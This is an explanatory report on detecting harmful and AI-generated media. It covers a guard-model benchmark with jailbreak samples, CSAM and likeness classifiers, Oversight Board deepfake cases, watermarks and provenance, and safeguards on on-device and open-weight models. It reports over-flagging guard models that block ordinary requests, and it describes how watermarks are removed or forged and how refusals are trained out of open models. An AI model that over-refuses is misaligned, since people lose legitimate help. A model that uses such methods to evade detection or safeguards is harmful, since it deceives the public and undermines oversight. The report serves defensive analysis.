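A service that samples one frame every five seconds has a 40% chance of sampling a two-second harmful scene. If its classifier recognises 80% of harmful frames, the service catches 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of these scenes. A still frame leaves out movement and sound, so it may not show whether two people are fighting or dancing.

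Very short scenes cause real disputes. The Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* concerns an eight-second Instagram video, reportedly AI-generated, in which a woman's underwear is visible in only a few frames. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds the Board to review its moderation decisions. Meta's software identified the video as possibly harmful and likely to spread the day after it was posted, but did not prioritise it for human review, so sampling was not the main obstacle in this case.

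### Judging picture, sound and words together

Filters that check images and text separately can miss harm that comes from the combination. Suppose a video shows someone pouring bleach into a measuring cup while a voice says, "A cup of this every morning cured my cough." The video gives dangerous medical advice, but a frame classifier would probably pass the picture because people measure bleach to clean floors, and a text filter would probably pass the sentence because it could be about tea.

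A multimodal guard model receives the picture, sound and words together, so it can in principle detect such combinations. *Omni-UBench*, published by Wang and colleagues in October 2026, compared how well 15 models do this. Seven were general omni models asked to judge whether a request was safe, and eight were guard models trained to do so. The benchmark has 183,977 samples from 37 existing collections, covering text, images, audio and video. About 22% are harmless, and more than half are jailbreaks.

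Each model received three scores out of 100:

- *Safety* measures how well the model identified harmful requests, both plain and disguised.
- *Usefulness* is the share of ordinary requests that it let through.
- *Reliability* measures how well it avoided false alarms in two kinds of trick test. One paired harmless media with wording typical of jailbreaks, such as "List steps in detail to perform this activity." The other replaced the harmful content with a blank picture, silence or meaningless text.

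The combined score is a geometric mean:

combined score = (safety × usefulness × reliability)^(1/3)

A model that flagged everything would score well on safety but zero on the other two measures, so its combined score would be zero. The table shows eight of the results.

| Model | Weights | Safety | Usefulness | Reliability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5, general | 311 billion | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
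| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general | Not published | 88.6 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 87.6 |
| OmniGuard-7B, guard | 7 billion | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, trained as a guard | 30 billion | 87.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, general | 30 billion | 73.5 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, guard | 7 billion | 85.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
| MultiGuard, guard | 7 billion | 83.5 | 96.3 | 26.4 | 59.7 |
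| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, general | 3 billion | 80.3 | 34.5 | 12.2 | 32.3 |

The smallest model's safety score of 80.3 is misleading because the model flagged almost everything. It let through only 7% of ordinary questions about pictures and called 87% of the blanked-out requests harmful.

Larger models were generally better. In the Qwen family, reliability rose from 12 with 3 billion weights to 72 with 7 billion and 89 with 30 billion. But training can make up for much of the difference in size. OmniGuard-3B was built on the weak 3-billion-weight Qwen model, yet its combined score is about 85, almost the same as OmniGuard-7B's. OmniGuard-3B has few false alarms but misses about a third of harmful requests. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B catches more harmful requests but blocks about a quarter of ordinary ones. None of the small guards did well at both catching harmful requests and allowing ordinary ones.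 MiMo-V2.5, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, did well at both without any special training as a guard, but it is far more expensive to run.

Training Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard raised its safety score by about 14 points but lowered its reliability by 12, so its combined score hardly changed.

Nearly all the models had difficulty detecting requests in which a harmless picture and harmless words were dangerous together. In a set of 150 such requests, the models detected 39% on average. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B detected the most, 73%, while OmniGuard-7B detected only 8%. The test used still images, so the bleach video might be harder to detect.

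Harmful requests were hardest to detect in video alone. On average, the models detected 42% of them in video, compared with 86% in text, 89% in images and 90% in audio. The video average includes Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard, which detected nearly all the harmful videos but also raised many false alarms. The other 11 models that could take video averaged 31%. When the same kind of request combined video with text and sound, the average rose to 93%, which suggests that the models rely heavily on words. They also did much better on a different collection of videos, so the low figure may partly reflect how these particular videos presented the harm.

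*Omni-UBench* tests requests to an AI model, not posts on a social network, and it doesn't report separate results for different accents. Social network moderators also have to judge news footage, jokes and arguments, and the same clip may be acceptable in one post and abusive in another. Even on the benchmark, four of the best guards averaged 90% accuracy on illegal activity and fraud, but only 55% on sensitive topics such as ethics and politics.

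### Abuse images that nobody has catalogued

Fingerprint matching is largely ineffective against generated CSAM because each new image has a new fingerprint, and an offender can produce thousands in a day. Once analysts find a generated image, they can add its fingerprint to a hash list, and NCMEC offers a list for such material, but this only stops people from sharing that image again.

Realistic generated pictures of children also create work for the police. When investigators receive a picture of an unknown child, they have to find out whether a real child needs help. If the picture is generated, they can search for days for someone who does not exist. They may also make the worse mistake of setting aside a photograph of a real child as artificial.

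On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier to help with both problems, announcing it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier looks for visual signs of abuse instead of a matching fingerprint. It gives each image a risk score so that reviewers can look at the most likely cases first, according to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. A separate signal indicates whether abuse material may be AI-generated. OpenAI developed the tool with help from NCMEC.

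In OpenAI's own test on user uploads, the new classifier flagged an estimated 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool and found roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, but this follows from the same result. If 52 flagged images include as many abusive ones as 100 did before, each is 100 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.9 times as likely to show abuse.

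Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives results from three companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were abuse material that nobody had catalogued. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualise children. The 72% measures how often a high-confidence flag was right, while the 90% measures how much of one kind of material the classifier found. Neither figure measures how many realistic abuse images it missed.

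The AI signal also doesn't rule out the involvement of a real child, since some generated images show real victims, such as Olivia. An investigator who used the signal to discard cases could miss these victims and any photographs that the classifier had wrongly marked as artificial.

The classifier is free, but OpenAI restricts who can use it. An organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST is a non-profit whose free software, Coop, does both. The restriction keeps the tool away from people with no training in handling such images. It might also make it harder for offenders to test their own images against the classifier until one goes undetected.

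The tool works on images, so a service that wants to check a video still has to choose which frames to send.

### Finding fakes of particular people

Platforms also offer tools that search new uploads for a particular person's face, using a picture that person provides. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* compares the company's tool to Content ID, which finds copyrighted music and video on the site. If the tool finds a match in AI-generated content, the person can review the video and ask YouTube to remove it. YouTube may refuse, because it makes exceptions for parody, satire and other material in the public interest.

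In March 2026, YouTube extended its likeness detection tool to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. YouTube later opened the tool to all adults, according to techyes' *Youtube likeness detection ai deepfake expansion all adults* (2026). The tool searches only for faces, so it would miss a cloned voice played over other footage.

TikTok began testing a similar tool with some US creators in July 2026. Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes* reports that creators must verify their identity with a live selfie scan and an identity document, which an outside company, Jumio, checks. This makes it harder to enrol another person's face, but possible victims must hand over more personal data.

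Both tools protect only people who know about them and sign up. They also leave much of the work to the person in the video, who has to look at each match and decide whether to complain. And they depend on telling generated clips from genuine ones, which is harder than recognising a face.

### Reports that no person reviewed

A platform may fail to review a fake even after people identify and report it. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video that falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and another person reported the video, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Both appealed, and again no person reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026).

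When the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta decided that the video broke none of its rules and did not need an AI label. PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026) reports that none of Meta's "trusted partner" organisations had flagged the video and that it did not appear to interfere with an election. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) adds that the uploader had not disclosed that it was AI-generated. A better detector might have led Meta to label the video, but the councillor had already told Meta about it.

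On 17 September 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. The majority considered it hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought it was aimed at the politician's supposed views and that political speech deserved more protection.

The members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had been merely false. Most would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some preferred a milder label, and others would have removed it, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice. They all accepted that the video was fake, so better detection would not have settled these disagreements.

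The Board decided a second case the same day, about a young Muslim woman who campaigns for better education on menstrual health. Someone had altered a television interview to show her exercising absurdly and eating junk food while giving health advice. Meta automatically closed both the report and the appeal, according to Infostart. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company's rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not cover invented conduct. TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* reports that the video was one of a series of fakes mocking the campaigner, some of which received tens of millions of views. The Board ordered Meta to remove this video too.

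The Oversight Board called Meta's safeguards "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made 12 recommendations across the two cases. It wants Meta to show high-risk fakes lower in feeds, put warning screens in front of some of them, and punish accounts that repeatedly share them. It also wants Meta to use signs of AI manipulation to decide which reports people should review first, which would address what went wrong in both cases. Meta said it would comply with the removal orders within seven days, but the recommendations are not binding. The Board had already asked for separate rules on AI-generated content earlier in 2026.

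### Wrongful removals and the people who review

Even an accurate guard makes many mistakes when harmful material is rare. MiMo-V2.5 found 79% of harmful requests that combined text and video, and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary questions about videos. Suppose it had the same error rates on a million uploads, of which 1,000 were harmful:

harmful uploads flagged: 0.79 × 1,000 = 790

harmless uploads flagged: 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980

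share of flags that are correct: 790 ÷ 20,770 ≈ 4%

A platform that automatically removed every flagged video would delete about 25 harmless ones for each harmful one. This is the main argument for having people check the flags, at least where a mistake has serious consequences.

Those consequences can be severe. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google flagged the photographs, closed his account and reported him. The police found that no crime had occurred, but Google did not restore the account.

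Removals can also restrict political speech. In *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024), the Oversight Board criticised Meta for over-enforcing its harassment rules against an altered picture of candidates. The Board had earlier found that two AI-generated nudes of public figures did break those rules. Software that detects only whether someone has altered a picture can't tell these cases apart.

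Human reviewers can consider context, but the work can harm them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former US moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In 2024 a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor. They were suing Meta and the contractor and had volunteered for assessment, so they may not be typical of moderators.

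OpenAI's guide recommends training and a well-being programme for reviewers, and tools that limit unnecessary exposure. Showing images small, blurred or in black and white until a reviewer needs more detail can help. Better classifiers reduce the number of reviewers needed, but expose each one to more abuse per hour. If a flagged image is twice as likely to show abuse, about half as many reviewers can find the same amount of material, but each sees twice as many abusive images in an hour. The company would have to halve each reviewer's time on the work to keep their exposure the same.

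## Can generated media be traced or detected?

To find out whether software generated a suspicious clip, an investigator can check for a signed record attached to the file, test for a hidden watermark, or look for traces that generators leave by accident. The first two methods work only if someone added the record or watermark in advance. The third doesn't require this, but it is wrong more often.

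| | Provenance record | Watermark | Forensic detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | The maker of the camera or generator, and every service that passes the file on | The generator's developer, and whoever runs the matching detector | Nobody |
| After compression | Often lost when a service re-encodes the file | Usually survives if the compression is mild | Less accurate |
| After re-recording from a screen or loudspeaker | Lost | Uncertain | Uncertain |
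| After editing | Survives if the editing software updates and signs it | Usually survives small changes, but may not survive heavy cropping | Varies with the edit |
| What a positive result shows | Who signed the file and what they stated about it | A participating tool probably made or edited at least part of it | The file resembles generated media |
| What a negative result shows | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Weak evidence that the file is genuine |

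### Signed records

The main standard for provenance records is the *Content Credentials* specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Under this standard, a camera app or generator writes statements about a file, such as which tool made it. It combines these statements with a cryptographic hash of the picture or sound to form a claim, then signs the claim with a secret key. The statements, claim and signature together form a *manifest*.

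Anyone can later check the signature and recompute the hash, which won't match the recorded one if the picture or sound has changed. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own manifest, so the file keeps a history of its changes.

A valid signature shows that the signer made the statements in a file's record and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the statements are true, so trust depends on who the signer is. Google is extending these records to photos and videos taken with the camera app on its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones, according to InfoQ (2026). However, a genuine, signed photograph can show a screen displaying a fake.

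The records are also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploading, downloading, resizing, changing the file format and taking a screenshot as possible causes. Anyone can also delete a record deliberately. A missing record is therefore almost no help in judging whether a recording is genuine, especially since most genuine recordings never had one.

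### Do platforms show the records?

In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its provenance record intact, to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a notice that was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator later ran a second test with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, dates this test to March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's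 first test.

Results also depended on the generator. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta apparently used a different metadata field for those images instead of attaching C2PA records.

These audits measured labels, which only indirectly show whether the records survived. A platform might keep a record without displaying it, or label a post because it detected a watermark. The tests were also easy because all the generators came from companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone trying to deceive people could choose a tool that adds no mark.

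### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot that destroys the attached record. The most widely used is Google's SynthID. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe its image version, which uses two neural networks trained together. An encoder changes the pixels slightly, and a decoder estimates whether a picture contains those changes. During training, software alters the pictures at random, for example by compressing or cropping them, and adjusts both networks to

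minimise: missed marks + false alarms

while keeping: visible change ≤ a fixed limit

The developers then choose how high the decoder's score must be to count as a detection. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed marks. A stronger mark is easier to detect, but people are more likely to see it. The mark can also hold a short message, such as which model made the picture, though a longer message is harder to recover after editing.

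A simpler design shows the statistics behind a detection. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VideoMarkBench*, tested two video watermarks that each hide a fixed sequence of 96 bits. The detector reads 96 bits from a video and counts how many match. In an unmarked video each bit should match about half the time by chance, giving around 48 matches. The detector reports a mark at 67 or more:

chance of a false alarm = [C(96, 67) + C(96, 68) + … + C(96, 96)] ÷ 2⁹⁶ < 0.0001

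Here C(96, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 96. The calculation assumes that the bits from unmarked videos behave like independent coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues warn that such assumptions have produced misleading error rates, so they measure false alarms on large collections of real images.

### What video and audio watermarks survive

Jiang and colleagues tested four watermarking methods on 1,350 videos from three generators. On unaltered videos, all four made almost no errors. The marks survived blurring and the removal or reordering of some frames, but every method began to miss marked videos under fairly strong compression with MPEG-4, a common video format. Ordinary editing almost never made an unmarked video look marked.

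Deliberate attacks were more successful. Attackers with a copy of the detector could remove or forge the marks of all three methods tested this way, with little visible damage to the video. Attackers who could only submit videos and see the detector's results could still remove marks after enough attempts, though forging them was harder.

Developers have to balance public access against security. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Xataka's *Google abre SynthID para comprobar si una imagen, vídeo o audio es* reports a limit of about 20 checks a day and 90 seconds per video. Such limits slow an attacker who needs many attempts, but they restrict a newsroom with many clips to check.

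Combining detection results across frames involves another tradeoff. If a few marked frames are enough for a detection, an attacker has to alter most of the video to remove the mark but only a few frames to forge it. Requiring a majority of frames to carry the mark makes forgery harder but removal easier.

Audio watermarks are most vulnerable to *neural codecs*, networks that compress a recording into tokens and then rebuild it. The rebuilt recording can sound the same but lose the small changes that formed the watermark. *NeuMark* (2026) reports that AudioSeal, a well-known audio watermark, did well after ordinary sound processing but degraded severely after neural codecs. Changes in playback speed were difficult for every method tested.

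Newer audio watermarks survive processing better. *DuraMark* (2026) adds its mark while a speech model is generating the sound, and its detector found more than 95% of marked recordings after each kind of processing tested. *MARC* (2026) also marks sound during generation. In one of its tests, the detector recovered 97% of the hidden bits after MP3 compression and 95% to 99% after neural codecs. Both methods need access to the speech model. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) describes a mark that software can add to finished speech. Training the system against two neural codecs also helped the mark survive others. Each paper reports tests of its own method, so independent tests may give less favourable results.

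Re-recording is a bigger gap in the evidence. Neither Jiang and colleagues' tests nor those in *DuraMark* include filming a screen or recording a loudspeaker. Re-recording crops, distorts and compresses the material at once, so a mark that survives each change separately might not survive them together.

### Public watermark detectors in practice

Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio with its SynthID watermark, according to Xataka. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also lists NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow.

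In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes used Google's SynthID watermark to show that a viral picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed was AI-generated. The watermark had survived screenshots on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

The detectors have also given wrong or contradictory answers. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot several times about an image the White House had posted. Gemini first reported a SynthID watermark and later reported that Google's AI had not made the image. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that when users asked about several files in one chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first file. Google says it has fixed this. The chatbot caused the July error, so a more reliable watermark would not have prevented it.

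Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found a more serious problem in October. Google's detector had classified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Even a correct detection doesn't mean the scene is invented, because someone may have used AI only to retouch a real photograph.

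Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal. NDTV's *Meta AI Image Detector Fails To Identify Some Of Its Own Cropped* reports that Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 images from Meta's generator. The detector recognised all the originals but missed 55% after they were cropped to between a third and a half of their size. With only 40 images, the true miss rate could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. Content Seal also doesn't work with SynthID or C2PA tools, according to Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA*. Someone checking an unknown picture may therefore have to try several detectors, and even if all of them find nothing, the picture could still come from a generator that adds no watermark.

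### Looking for accidental traces

A forensic detector is usually a classifier trained on real and generated clips, and it needs no cooperation from the generator's developer. According to NVIDIA, the detector it launched widely in July 2026 analyzes faint statistical patterns in the pixels, not what the video shows. It scores each frame from 0 for real to 1 for generated, then combines these scores into one for the whole video.

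In NVIDIA's tests, the detector was up to 92% accurate on uncompressed video, 87% at 15% compression and 82% at 50%. Accuracy on social media is probably closer to the lower figures, because platforms compress most uploads. Biometric Update's *Nvidia brings synthetic video detection to enterprise AI platform* points out that NVIDIA has published no false-positive rate. NVIDIA also hasn't published results for individual generators.

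Accuracy is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. One of the test sets listed in NVIDIA's *synthetic-video-detector* (2026) has 300 real videos and 1,400 generated ones per generator. A program that labeled every video as generated would score at least 1,400 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 82% on it, despite being wrong about every real one. NVIDIA reports 85.64% accuracy for the first version on a different set of 4,000 videos, but doesn't state how many were real. It describes the detector as "intentionally biased toward false positives over false negatives".

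A later version reached 94.5% on an internal test, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Unveils a New AI Tool to Help Newsrooms Detect Synthetic Video*. Its AUC was 0.96, which means a randomly chosen generated video would score higher than a randomly chosen real one about 96% of the time.

New generators may leave different traces. NVIDIA trained the first version of its detector on videos from only four open-weight generators. The company says the traces carry over to other generator designs, but *SynthForensics* (2026) reports that leading detectors failed on videos of people from five text-to-video models. Training on the new videos helped, so developers may have to keep retraining detectors as generators change.

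Some detectors may have learned to rely on watermarks. *RobustSora* (2025) tested ten models and found that they were worse at recognising generated videos once the watermarks had been removed. A control test showed that damage from the removal explained at most two percentage points of the drop. A detector that relies on watermarks would do worst on the videos that most need one, those from generators that add no watermark.

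### Why most flagged clips can be genuine

Like moderation filters, detectors of generated media produce mostly false alarms when what they look for is rare. Suppose 1% of clips are generated, and the detector is right 90% of the time on both real and generated clips. Among 10,000 clips:

generated clips flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90

real clips flagged: 0.10 × 9,900 = 990

share of flags that are correct: 90 ÷ 1,080 ≈ 8%

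Only about one flagged clip in twelve is generated. With 82% accuracy on both kinds, the share would fall to about one in 23.

How often the detector's flags are correct depends heavily on what share of the checked clips are generated. If half are, 90% of the flags are correct. A fact-checker who examines only suspicious-looking clips can therefore learn much more from a flag than a platform that scans every upload. NVIDIA advises newsrooms to use the detector's score to decide which clips need closer review, and to leave the final judgment to people.

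Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than finding more fakes. Gowal and colleagues compared watermark detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If a detector with that rate found 90% of the generated clips in the example, it would wrongly flag only about 10 real ones, and 90% of its flags would be correct. But it could find that many only if nearly all the generated clips carried a watermark it could read.

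False alarms may also be most common in photographs where they matter most, such as those from war zones. The head of ZeroGPT, a company that makes AI detectors, told NewsGuard that compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause errors, and that war-zone photographs often have several of these features. If a detector wrongly flags such a photograph as AI-generated, anyone who wants to deny what it shows can cite the result as apparently scientific evidence.

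### Can an open-weight generator mark its output?

SynthID adds its mark to a finished image in a separate step. Gowal and colleagues consider this an advantage because a company can easily update the step or switch it on and off. Users of an open-weight model have the same control. For example, the original Stable Diffusion software included a separate watermarking step that users could leave out.

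One proposal is to train the mark into the model's weights so there is no separate step to omit. In 2023 Pierre Fernandez and colleagues did this with a method called Stable Signature. They retrained the last part of an image model, which produces the full-size picture, to put a mark in every picture. Their detector recognised more than 90% of the pictures even after they were cropped to a tenth of their area, with less than one false alarm per million. They also reported that trying to train the mark away visibly damaged the pictures.

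That last result did not hold up. In 2024 Yuepeng Hu and colleagues used a different form of further training to remove the mark while preserving the quality of the pictures. Further training can also remove a model's refusals.

Watermarks in audio models may last longer. In 2024, Robin San Roman and colleagues watermarked the training data of a music generator, which then learned to produce watermarked music. After further training of the generator, their detector still recognised its output more than 75% of the time, at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. A watermark can therefore survive some changes to a model, though someone trying to remove it may choose more effective ones.

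Trained-in marks would still help trace media from people who run a model exactly as they downloaded it, which may be most users. They offer much less protection against skilled offenders, who already retrain image models at home. They also can't affect unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

Signing genuine recordings in the camera avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the generator. A news agency could require signed footage from its own photographers, but it could not reasonably demand the same from a witness with an older phone, or treat the missing signature as evidence of forgery.

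## What control is left once a model is on the user's device?

Someone who runs an open-weight image generator can leave out its watermark, because the watermarking software runs on their own computer. Most other safeguards of a hosted service have the same weakness once a model leaves the provider's servers. The developer's remaining control depends on whether the model reaches users as a closed part of the phone's software or as a file anyone can alter.

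Voice cloning illustrates the difference. In 2026 xAI added a cloning feature to its hosted tools. Social Media Today's *Custom voice models added to xAI's Grok toolset* describes the feature's two-step check. The speaker reads a phrase aloud, and software compares a transcript with the expected words. It then compares the speaker's voice with the voice in the full recording, so a recording of somebody else should fail. Every request passes through xAI's servers, so the company can also keep a record, close an account or switch the feature off.

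A phone maker could ship a closed cloning model with the same check. The model's refusals would still work, because they are in the weights. But the check could reject a hundred attempts on one phone without the company finding out. If the phone reported these attempts, users would lose some of the privacy that on-device models offer. A ban would take effect only when the phone next connected. With an open-weight model, the user can delete the check, keep no logs and ignore any ban.

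### Updating a closed model and keeping its weights secret

The maker of a closed on-device model can still correct it through software updates. On Android, apps use Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore, which downloads new versions of the model. Google can therefore replace a faulty model for many apps without help from each app's developer. Updating the model is slower than changing a filter on a server, since each phone has to be online and have room for the new file. Older phones may also not be able to run the new version. At the end of August 2026, for example, a correction made only in Gemini Nano 4 would have reached almost none of the phones with an earlier version.

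Updates also don't affect copies that people have already extracted. A user who extracts the weights from a phone can alter them as with any open-weight model. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that most mobile apps left their models unprotected. The rest encrypted the file, but the phone has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an attacker who controls the operating system can then copy them from memory.

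Many phones have hardware that could prevent this. Arm's TrustZone divides the processor and memory into an ordinary part, which runs apps and the main operating system, and a protected part that the ordinary part cannot read. Developers designed the protected part for small jobs, but an 8-bit language model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 gigabytes of memory. If the phone reserves that much protected memory permanently, other apps can't use it. If the phone waits for a request before reserving it, then finding the memory, reading the model file and decrypting it can add 11.6 seconds before the first word.

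TZ-LLM shortens the wait by taking advantage of the fixed order in which a model uses its weights. While the processor works on one part of the model, the system loads and decrypts the next. It also lets the protected part use the phone's AI chip. Without that chip, the test model needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. Compared with an unprotected system that used the same loading method, the first word took 5% to 28% longer on average, depending on the model and test, and later words came 1% to 5% more slowly. Wang and colleagues measured this on a development board, not a commercial phone. Their design does not protect against physical attacks on the memory chips or attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing.

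A cheaper approach keeps only the light calculations in the protected part and hands the heavy ones to ordinary hardware, with the weights disguised. Suppose *W* is a table of weights, *X* is the input and *R* is a secret mask:

disguised weights = *W* + *R*

*X*(*W* + *R*) − *XR* = *XW*

The ordinary hardware computes the first product, and the protected part subtracts *XR* to get the right answer. If *R* is completely random, the disguise is strong, but computing *XR* takes as much work as computing *XW*, so the scheme saves no work. Practical schemes therefore use simpler disguises, such as masks with a regular structure, or shuffling and rescaling the columns of the table.

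Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several published schemes for disguising a model's weights preserve much of the information about the direction of each column. For example, rescaling turns a column of (2, 4) into (6, 12), which points in the same direction. Companies often build a private model by training a public one further, so an attacker can match the disguised columns to the public model's. With a small amount of extra data from querying the private model, the attack produced close imitations of it. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that defeated their attack, but they did not test it against an attack designed for it, and their largest model had 1.5 billion weights.

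Protected memory keeps the weights secret but does not control what people ask, so a jailbreak works as well as before. Secrecy also matters less for safety when a similar model is already public. Gemini Nano 4 is closely related to some of the public Gemma 4 models, so someone who wants a phone-sized Google model without refusals has little reason to steal the weights from a phone. Theft would matter more if a closed model had a dangerous ability that no open-weight model had.

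### Altered copies of open-weight models

Removing refusals from an open-weight model is cheap. Safety training mostly changes whether a model uses the information stored in its weights, and doesn't remove that information. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Automated tools have since let people with no expertise do this, and most users don't need the tools because they can download a model that someone else has altered.

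Sokhansanj searched names and descriptions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for any that suggested weakened safeguards. By 9 September 2025, there were 8,608 matching repositories (collections of files), with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and five original models. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the originals with 19.2%.

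The download total doesn't show how many people use the models, because one person may download a model many times, for example each time they rent a new server. The site also showed no download figure for about a tenth of the repositories. The search terms included "roleplay", which many people use for harmless fiction. For comparison, one unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads alone.

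10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a newer count of 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, most of them made by other people, as of early March 2026. This count and the earlier one used different searches, so the difference between them does not measure growth. Within 10a Labs' own data, the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the repositories and did not check the results by hand.

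The copies make removal much less effective. One person who had posted 936 compressed models no longer has an account on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that other copies are still circulating. However, three accounts are responsible for 52% of the compressed versions, so a website that acted against a few such accounts would make altered models harder for casual users to find, though anyone who had already downloaded one would keep it.

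Neither count shows how people use the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended them, and an AI classifier labeled a quarter of these explicitly malicious. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions lawful uses such as security research and simulating terrorist plots for the police.

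### The withdrawal of VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open-weight speech model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. It can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Eleven days later Microsoft withdrew the speech-generating code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) states that the company had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but does not describe what they had done.

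The larger version of the model disappeared from Microsoft's page at the same time, but someone had uploaded a complete copy on 4 September, the day before Microsoft's notice. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it. According to AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a page offering one such copy, that permission still applies to the released weights. The page also supplies the code that Microsoft removed and other users preserved.

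The copies were still easy to find a year later. cstr's compressed version, *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, had 1,890 downloads in one month in spring 2026. In August an account named VibeVoice offered the large model in a form that works with a widely used software library, along with instructions for cloning a voice. Microsoft itself had not withdrawn everything. In July 2026 its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still included the smaller model's weights, with about 35,100 downloads shown.

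AEmotion Studio's page lists three safeguards that it describes as part of the weights: a spoken notice that the speech is AI-generated, a hidden watermark, and a log of requests for detecting abuse. The log cannot be part of the weights, because weights are only numbers. When a model runs on someone's own computer, logging requires software that records each request and sends it to somebody.

Microsoft changed its approach for its next speech model, released in December 2025. Partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, it supplied a fixed set of preprocessed voices and asked users who wanted others to contact the company (Microsoft, 2025). AEmotion Studio notes that Microsoft did not publish the component needed to add new voices. Leaving out a component protects against misuse better than a rule does, although someone with enough skill might build a replacement.

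ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had more control in a similar case because it hosted the model. In February 2026 a journalist's outlet found that the company's Seedance 2.0 video model could closely imitate a person's voice from a photograph. ByteDance suspended the feature within days of the model's release, according to The News International's *ByteDance suspends viral Seedance 2.0 photo-to-voice feature*. Existing clips remained, but nobody could use the feature to make more.

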